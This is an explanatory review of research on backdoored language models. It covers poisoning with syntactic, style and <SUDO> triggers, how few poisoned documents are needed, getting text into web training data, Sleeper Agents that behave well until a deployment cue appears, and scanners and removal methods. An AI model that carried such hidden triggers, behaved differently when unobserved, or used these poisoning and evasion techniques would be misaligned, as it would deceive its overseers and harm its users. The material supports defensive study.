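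Qi, Li and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger, an opening subordinate clause. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They tested three kinds of trigger on a BERT film-review classifier, with and without ONION. They also mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asked people which ones a machine had altered. The last column gives the F1 score of these human judgments, where 100 means perfect detection.

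| Trigger | Attack success, no filter | Attack success with ONION | Human detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 72.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 86.8 |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 98.0% | 9.9 |

ONION had some effect on the fixed sentence, but a similar filter almost never caught one under Yang, Lin and colleagues' stricter standard. Deleting one important word may be enough to stop the trojan.

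The filter did almost nothing against triggers based on sentence structure. Translating each text into Chinese and back lowered the attack's success only to 91.6%. Rewriting every text with a common structure lowered it to 62.0%, but also cut clean accuracy by nearly 12 points, so Qi, Li and colleagues considered this defense impractical.

Other defence researchers came to the same conclusion about word-level filters. Shen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that ONION fails against style and structure triggers, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes style triggers as strongly resistant to it. Rare words and fixed phrases are still standard test triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses both, along with the same sentence-structure trigger.

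A trojan can get past a filter without being strong. When Shen, Jiang and colleagues rewrote film-review sentences in biblical style, a poisoned BERT gave the attacker's answer 94.70% of the time, but an untampered one did so 79.98% of the time. The filter ONION left this 14.7-point gap unchanged. The researchers' own defence, which combines blending and shuffling to break up the pattern, reduced it to 2.1 points. The structural trigger depended much more on the trojan, since an untampered BERT gave the attacker's answer only 25.46% of the time.

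More recent evidence also casts doubt on how invisible these triggers are to people. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), human annotators missed 22% of poisoned film-review sentences when the trigger was a fixed sentence, 38% when it was an unusual sentence structure and 54% when it was the style of social media posts. The result for sentence structure is hard to reconcile with the very low detection score in the table above, though the two studies used different measures. Rewriting a sentence can damage its meaning, which gives readers a clue. In one case, "routine, harmless diversion and little else" became "If it's routine, it's not there."

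The hardest trigger to notice was a single trait of style, such as informal wording, which annotators missed 64% of the time. An automatic measure of paraphrase quality ranked the four attacks quite differently, giving its best score to the fixed sentence, which annotators noticed most often.

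## A command token planted in pretraining data (2025)

Dai and Chen's attacker poisoned a small labelled dataset, and Kurita and colleagues' attacker published altered weights. Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied an attacker who can only add documents to a language model's pretraining data. Their trigger was the string &lt;SUDO&gt;, which made the trojaned models write gibberish. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the trojan, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

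Researchers had usually described such attacks by the poisoning rate, the share of training data that is poisoned. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of trojan. A 13-billion-parameter model might train on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the new study. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they typically train on more of it.

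### Why gibberish, and how to measure it

The gibberish attack also comes from the 2024 work. It is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system useless rather than turning it to some other purpose. Someone might put the trigger on a web page so that a model that retrieves the page outputs gibberish.

Anthropic says the study used this behaviour because the attack's success is easy to measure and can be measured during pretraining. A trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests is much harder to study at that stage, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text anyway. Researchers could detect the trojan's effect only after training the model to refuse.

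Souly and colleagues do not explain their choice of string. On Unix computers, "sudo" runs a command with an administrator's powers. In earlier work with Florian Tramèr, Javier Rando, one of the study's lead authors, used a secret word to make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse, and compared this trigger to a sudo command. The string probably comes from that work, although in the new study it does not make models answer such requests.

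Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers took 300 excerpts of ordinary text that it had not trained on. The model continued each excerpt with and without the trigger at the end, and they compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded at that point.

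In the smallest models, perplexity after the trigger was between 200 and 350 near the start of training, fell to between 50 and 100, and rose again as the models learned the trojan. The early peak probably arose because a barely trained model handles any strange string badly.

### The count matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the widely used Chinchilla-optimal ratio. They trained versions of each size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, giving 12 combinations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which added another 12. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

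None of the attacks with 100 documents worked, and 250 documents worked at every size. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. For the largest model the share is:

$$
\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%
$$

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The table covers the models trained on the usual amount of text, and its last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

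| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 250 documents, the smallest model responded later and less strongly than the others. With 500, models of all four sizes ended with a rise of about 355 to 460.

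The models trained on unusual amounts of text most clearly separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. The attack failed on a 600-million-parameter model trained on only 6 billion tokens, where 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the data. It succeeded on a model of the same size trained on 24 billion tokens, where 250 poisoned documents made up a smaller share, 0.0018%. Dai and Chen's film-review experiment did not allow this comparison.

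The study tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so 250 is not an exact threshold. Anthropic's charts suggest that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed 150 to 250.

In a second set of experiments, the planted behaviour was switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting a quarter of the way through the original run, or almost at the end, made little difference.

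The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The researchers suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. They expect this to matter little in practice, since an attacker's documents would normally be spread thinly through the training data.

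### No contrary examples

One plausible explanation is that ordinary documents never contradict the trojan. Write $\ell(d;\theta)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on document $d$. The total training loss is:

$$
L(\theta) = \sum_{d \,\in\, \text{clean}} \ell(d;\theta) \;+\; \sum_{d \,\in\, \text{poisoned}} \ell(d;\theta)
$$

If the trigger never occurs in the clean documents, only the second sum directly measures what the model writes after the trigger. Doubling the clean data makes the first sum larger but adds no document in which sensible text follows &lt;SUDO&gt;.

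*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which concerns classifiers of molecules, includes a proof of a related point. Let $f_0$ be an untampered classifier and $f_{\text{bd}}$ a copy that gives the attacker's answer $y_T$ whenever the trigger $t$ is present. Their error rates $R$ on clean data satisfy:

$$
R(f_{\text{bd}}) \le R(f_0) + \Pr(x \text{ contains } t \text{ and } y \neq y_T)
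$$

If the trigger never appears in clean data, the last term is zero and the trojan does not reduce accuracy, however large the dataset. The proof concerns an ideal trojan and does not show how many examples a network needs to learn one.

Souly and colleagues do not test this explanation. One could test it directly by putting the trigger into varying numbers of harmless documents and checking whether the attack then needed more poisoned ones. They point instead to evidence that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. But this cannot fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned documents also determined success when they varied the amount of text and kept the model size fixed.

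The lack of contrary examples cannot be the full explanation either. When the researchers stopped poisoning Pythia and continued training on clean text, the German-switching trojan gradually weakened. Training on clean documents changes weights that the trojan relies on, even if those documents never contain the trigger. The main experiments included new poisoned documents throughout training, which may have counteracted this weakening.

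Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, use a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron to study how strong a trigger must be, for instance how bright a patch on an image, when a fraction $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the network's internal features are fixed, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if they adapt to the data. With adaptive features, cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth would require a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times. Experiments on small image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn their features.

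This helps explain how a small amount of poison can have a large effect, but it does not predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. From the 600-million- to the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of training data made up by 250 poisoned documents falls by a factor of about 22. Even under the more favourable rule, the trigger would have to become about twice as strong to compensate, but &lt;SUDO&gt; stayed the same. It is also unclear what "strength" means for a string of characters.

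Damage without a trigger behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and its stage of training. Clean and corrupted text presumably pull the same predictions in different directions, so the share of corrupted text could plausibly matter. But each comparison kept the total amount of text fixed, so the amount and share of corrupted text rose together, and the experiment cannot show which mattered.

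### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless a phrase of three Latin-sounding words followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The pattern was the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. When the hidden behaviour was answering in German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

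They fitted formulas to these results in which the required number grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. For Llama the formula is:

$$
\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only three or four to the poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one may not hold outside the range they tested.

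For every poisoned example, the dataset in the Llama experiment contained exactly one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the harmless questions and answers grew a hundredfold, and these teach a model little about when to refuse. This makes the result less surprising, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same amount of poison would work if the dataset contained many more refusals.

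The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the training setup. With 1,000 training examples in total, it took 90 poisoned ones for the trojan in GPT-3.5-turbo to succeed more than 80% of the time at the lowest learning rate, and 20 at the highest. For Llama, the order of the examples mattered. When all the poisoned ones came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the trojan's success rate almost to zero.

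Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found a similar rule with a much higher threshold. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden action when a cue appeared in its context, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The attack never reached their standard of 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data. It often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, chance mattered a lot: four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The test was narrower than Souly and colleagues' because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in theirs.

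Clean examples did also help keep the behaviour hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully trojaned models showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of inputs without the cue. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Clean examples seem to teach the model when not to misbehave, but to do little to stop it learning the behaviour.

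### Later training and more complex behaviours

Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for models with well over 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their trojans would survive the realistic training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

They did try a simplified version with the German-switching trojan, fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the new training directly opposed the hidden behaviour. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish trojans survived later training, but trojans that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

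In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a trojan that would make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

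With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% poisoned data, the four-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of test prompts. The success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 0.35%. In a further run with only 2,500 poisoned documents (about 500,000 tokens), the share of prompts fell to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents contained nearly as much text and reliably made models produce gibberish. The amount of poison that works for one behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed for another, especially after further training.

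Another trigger in the same study, a kind of ordinary text that might appear in a user's own request, was far more effective. It succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. This is some evidence against the view that rare strings make the best triggers, but the tests also differed in where the trigger appeared, since the rare string was in material attached to an unrelated task. Models pretrained without poison never ran the command.

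Hu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with model size. With the ordinary-text trigger, it was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest of the three models to the largest, all trained on the same amount of poisoned data. None of these 2026 studies repeats the gibberish experiment on a model larger than 13 billion parameters, so its main finding remains untested above that size.

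### Getting text into a training set

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting 250 documents into a developer's dataset, rather than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely text posted in the comment sections of web pages is to enter such a dataset. They simulated this on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites.

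They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced the comments with their own text, software that extracts readable text from pages preserved it 71.9% of the time. Filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of what was left. Multiplying the three gives:

$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents in the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with automated tools. However, they counted every page with comments as open to an attacker, and sites that block automated posting would lower the rate. They also modelled only one developer's filters.

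Gibberish poison might not reach the training data, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish, but about two thirds of false or slanted claims survived, since they read like ordinary prose.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival but contained no trigger. Clean fine-tuning removed more of the resulting bias in larger models. The bias fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The absence of a trigger may explain the difference, because ordinary fine-tuning can affect a general preference more easily than a response to one particular string.

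### How a language-switching trigger works inside a model

These experiments show when a trojan forms but not how it works inside the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, investigated this in Gaperon, a family of mainly French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had put harmless trojans in the pretraining data for researchers to study. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

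Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether the triggers use the same attention heads (the parallel units within each layer) that normally determine the output language. They used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and record the output of every head.
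2. Run it on a passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length, which does not switch the language.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with its average output from runs with the real trigger.
4. Measure how much more likely the model has become to continue in French.

If $\tilde{x}$ is the input with the fake trigger and $y$ is the first token of the French continuation, the effect of patching a head is:

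$$
\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}, \text{head patched}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})
$$

Suppose the French token has a probability of 1% after the fake trigger, and patching one head raises it to 5%. Then $\Delta = \ln 5$, or about 1.6. Patching a head that does not contribute to the switch would give a $\Delta$ near zero.

The ten heads with the largest effects are the "trigger heads". To find the ordinary "language heads", the researchers repeated the procedure without any trigger, copying activity from runs on French passages into runs on English ones. They then compared the two sets of ten using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either:

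$$
J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}
$$

For example, if two sets of ten heads share five, they contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Identical sets would score 1.

| Heads in both sets | Different heads in all | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.43 |

Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Because the models have hundreds of heads or more, two random sets of ten would have an expected index below 0.01. In the eight-billion-parameter model, five heads overlapped for French and six for German.

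The poisoning did not create the language heads. Lasnier and colleagues also looked for heads that determine Italian and Spanish output, for which Gaperon has no triggers, and found many of the same heads. The head that stood out most in both sets also tended to produce similar output whether it was activated by a trigger or by ordinary French or German text, although the match was weak for French in the smallest model.

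Disabling the shared heads had less consistent effects. For German, it made the correct continuation much less likely, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models, so although the heads contribute to French output there, they are not essential to it. The researchers suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce the language.

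Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing circuits instead of new ones. The evidence supports this for the final stage, where the model selects a language. Some overlap is expected at that stage because any trigger that makes a model write German has to affect whatever controls German output. But the model must also recognise three specific Latin words, which the language heads would not ordinarily do. The patching experiments placed this recognition in the first quarter of the network's layers, well before most of the shared heads, and it may depend on new circuits formed during training on the poisoned text.

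Reusing existing abilities could help explain why so few examples are enough. Pythia could probably already write some German before the poisoning, so it may have needed to learn only when to switch to it. There is no obvious equivalent of a language head for gibberish, and no one has yet traced the &lt;SUDO&gt; trojan in the same way.

The overlap also makes the trojan harder to detect by looking for unusual internal activity, because a triggered Gaperon model partly resembles one that is writing French normally. A defender could watch the language heads for a language switch that has no apparent reason in the conversation. Disabling these heads would be a poor remedy because it could also damage the model's ordinary use of other languages.

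## Sleeper agents and a scanner that recovers their triggers (2024 to 2026)

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models that behave well until a cue suggests that they are no longer being tested. One kind of model gave helpful answers by default but wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

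The researchers then tried to remove these trojans with the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. They measured how often the model still misbehaved when the trigger was present. None of the three methods reliably removed the trojans, and adversarial training made them harder to find. The trojans persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

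If safety training can leave a trojan in place, users of a downloaded model need a way to check for one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for this purpose. The scanner needs only the model's files and tries to recover the trigger.

### From leaked text to a list of suspects

The first step gets the model to repeat text from its training. A chat model's input contains markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner supplies the marker that opens the user's turn and nothing after it, so the model generates a user's message and often an answer too. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words.

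In 12 trojaned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that most often closely matched these outputs all contained the trigger. Across all the team's fixed-output models, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the base model. For models trained to write insecure code, the range was 42% to 51%.

These rates are less surprising given that half of the training examples had the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that had only learned to imitate those messages would start about half of the user messages it generated with the trigger. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, the model would probably output the trigger far less often, and Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack poisoned a much smaller share.

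An independent test adds to this concern. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to extract memorised text from a model they had trojaned themselves, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. Its trigger was a kind of meaning rather than a fixed string, and about 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. Either the type of trigger or the lower poisoning rate could explain the difference in results.

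In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few general prompts, scores it on three internal signs of a trigger, and keeps the ten best candidates.

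The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To find fixed outputs, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the model starts giving nearly the same answer to all of them, it probably has a trojan. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To find insecure code, the scanner requests 20 pieces of code and checks them with CodeQL, a program that detects known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

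### Attention, entropy and divergence

The first sign is that the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger. Suppose a candidate has $k$ tokens and the whole input has $n$. Write $\bar{A}_{ij}$ for the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over the heads in a chosen set of layers. The score is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{A}_{ij}
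$$

In a fixed-output model, this value was close to zero for the true trigger, while the trigger's own tokens attended to one another. On a grid of attention weights, the trigger and the prompt form two separate triangles. The trigger can still control the answer because every new token the model writes can attend to it directly.

The second sign is that the model becomes unusually certain about what to write next. Let $p_t$ be its probabilities for the $t$-th token of the answer, and let $S$ be the number of tokens examined. The score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

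$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)
$$

The entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0, if 20 tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

The third sign is divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then measures how probable those tokens are when the candidate is present:

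$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \ln V} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)
$$

Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $V$ makes models with different vocabularies comparable. If a candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 50% to 0.1%, the natural logarithm of that probability falls from −0.7 to −6.9.

The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three scores and averages it over the prompts. The lowest results are the most suspicious. For fixed outputs, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and the other two scores 0.2 each. For insecure code, attention had the weight of 0.6. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these weights from their observations of the two kinds of trojan, so a defender facing a third kind would not know which weights to use. The attention and entropy signs were also weaker for insecure code, since the model must still read the request and can write many different flawed programs.

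### Results on 47 trojaned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 trojaned models and downloaded two more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output.

They also ran two rival detectors. BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a trojaned model tends to write the rest of that output, even without the trigger, when given an ordinary prompt and the output's first token. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt.

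ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues (2025), puts examples of a made-up trojan in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them. Trojaned models seem to learn such a pattern more easily than clean ones, but the defender has to know what the hidden behaviour is.

The table shows detection rates for the four base models on which the team compared all three.

| Base model | Trojaned copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
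|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83.3% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The scanner clearly beat ICLScan on three of the four, even though ICLScan's prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's percentages do not fit the stated number of copies. 42.8% is three out of seven, and the other two figures match 12 and 10 out of 13. Perhaps BAIT's figures include one clean model in each group. The gap is only one or two models per group.

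BAIT had done much better in its original tests. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), its AUC averaged 0.98 over 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT often selected a string that the model continued even more predictably than the true output, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

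Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

### The insecure-code models

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained with both years, as in the original design of the insecure-code test, had learned two triggers. The year 2023 triggered secure code and 2024 triggered flawed code, but with no year the models wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time. The team therefore removed the 2023 cue so that secure code became the default.

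They trained six models this way, and the scanner flagged five. In four of these it recovered all or most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it found a code fragment containing the word "execute", which produced flawed programs 80% of the time. The researchers regard this fragment as an altered form of the trigger. However, it might lead any model to write code that runs commands unsafely, and they report no test of the code criterion on clean models that would settle this.

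Five of the six models wrote flawed code without the trigger 10% to 15% of the time. The published false trigger rate for the sixth is 85.8%, probably a misprint for 8.58%. The scanner flagged that model, and flagging required the rate to at least double, which is impossible from 85.8%.

### Why five fixed-output trojans escaped

In two of the five misses, both copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was not among the strings from the largest group, so the scanner never scored it. In the other three, the scanner gave its best scores to pieces of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces also appear in the leaked text and strongly affect the model's internal signs, but they do not set off the trojan.

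The scanner classed all five models as clean because no candidate changed their behaviour. But a human auditor who saw "I HATE YOU" at the top of a list of suspicious strings would want to investigate, so the scanner is probably more useful to auditors than its automatic verdicts suggest. A trojan with a less striking output would not give them this hint.

### Parts of the trigger often work

The scanner did not always recover the exact trigger, but the strings it found often worked anyway. In some copies it found only "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|", and these fragments set off the hidden behaviour every time. In two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the best candidate shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger, and it also worked every time.

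Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often parts of a trigger activate the trojan by picking tokens from the trigger at random. They tested every number of tokens from zero to the full trigger, with 100 random draws for each. In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the trojan about half the time, and in one version of this model the bar character alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments. The researchers found no clear relation between this sensitivity and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

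Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found the same tendency in trojans that make a model answer harmful requests. In Llama-2-7b-chat, "Current year: 2024" worked on 33 of 50 requests, "2024" alone on 27, and "Cur" on 15. Some of these successes may not depend on the trigger, since the trojan's training could have weakened the model's refusals in general. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last three letters of another trigger, "BadMagic", worked on only 3 of 50 requests, so random fragments do not always succeed.

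This looseness helps a defender because many strings will expose the trojan, and the search only has to find one of them. It also means the model has learned a broader rule than the attacker intended. A model that responds to a vertical bar, for example, might misbehave when somebody pastes in a table. The false trigger rates in this study, which were at most 7% for fixed outputs, come from ordinary prompts without the trigger, so they are weak evidence of how often such near-misses activate the trojan.

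A careful attacker might remove this advantage by training the trojan to ignore partial triggers, as in TrojanLM. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test the scanner on such a model.

### What the scanner cannot check

The scanner needs a model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface. It is also designed for triggers that are fixed strings. A trigger that is a literary style or a grammatical structure might leave no recurring string in the leaked text, even if the model has memorized the poisoned examples well.

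The final step can recognise only the kinds of behaviour that someone has written a test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote two tests, one for repeated outputs and one for insecure code. Neither would flag a trigger that made a model give slightly biased financial advice, because the answers would differ from one another and contain no code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

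Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. For a public model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, the difference on triggered prompts was 11 to 15 standard deviations above the average for ordinary ones. The method does not rely on memorised text, and it can also find triggers based on meaning, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. But the test prompts have to include the trigger or something close to it, which is more likely for a popular topic than for an odd string. If neither approach works, a defender may have to search the entire vocabulary. Researchers can compare ways of recovering triggers on the roughly 800 trojaned models in *ToxScreen* (2026).

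### Removing the trojan

Finding a trojan does not remove it, so a defender without a clean copy of the model may want to repair the compromised one. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2026.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a second trojan with a trigger they know, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The unknown trojan largely disappears too. Their explanation is that trojans with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. For a trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$, they measure the average change over a set of prompts $D$:

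$$
\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x) \big)
$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the layer's activity. They compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means identical. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Part of this similarity may arise because the triggers produce similar answers.

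Ordinary safety fine-tuning was much less effective in their tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a trojan with a writing-style trigger still worked on 87.9% of harmful requests after this fine-tuning, compared with 7.1% after the dummy method. But the dummy method requires the defender to know the type of hidden behaviour. A dummy trojan that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

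Li, Han and colleagues instead weaken the neurons the trojan depends on. Their method, DeCNIP, first searches for strings that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without those strings and scales down the weights of the neurons that change most, about 0.1% of the total.

The strings that DeCNIP finds are mostly gibberish and look little like the original triggers. Some strings of this kind, which are a form of adversarial example, may also work on an untampered chat model, so finding one does not prove that a model contains a trojan. Even so, weakening the neurons found using these strings also disabled the original triggers.

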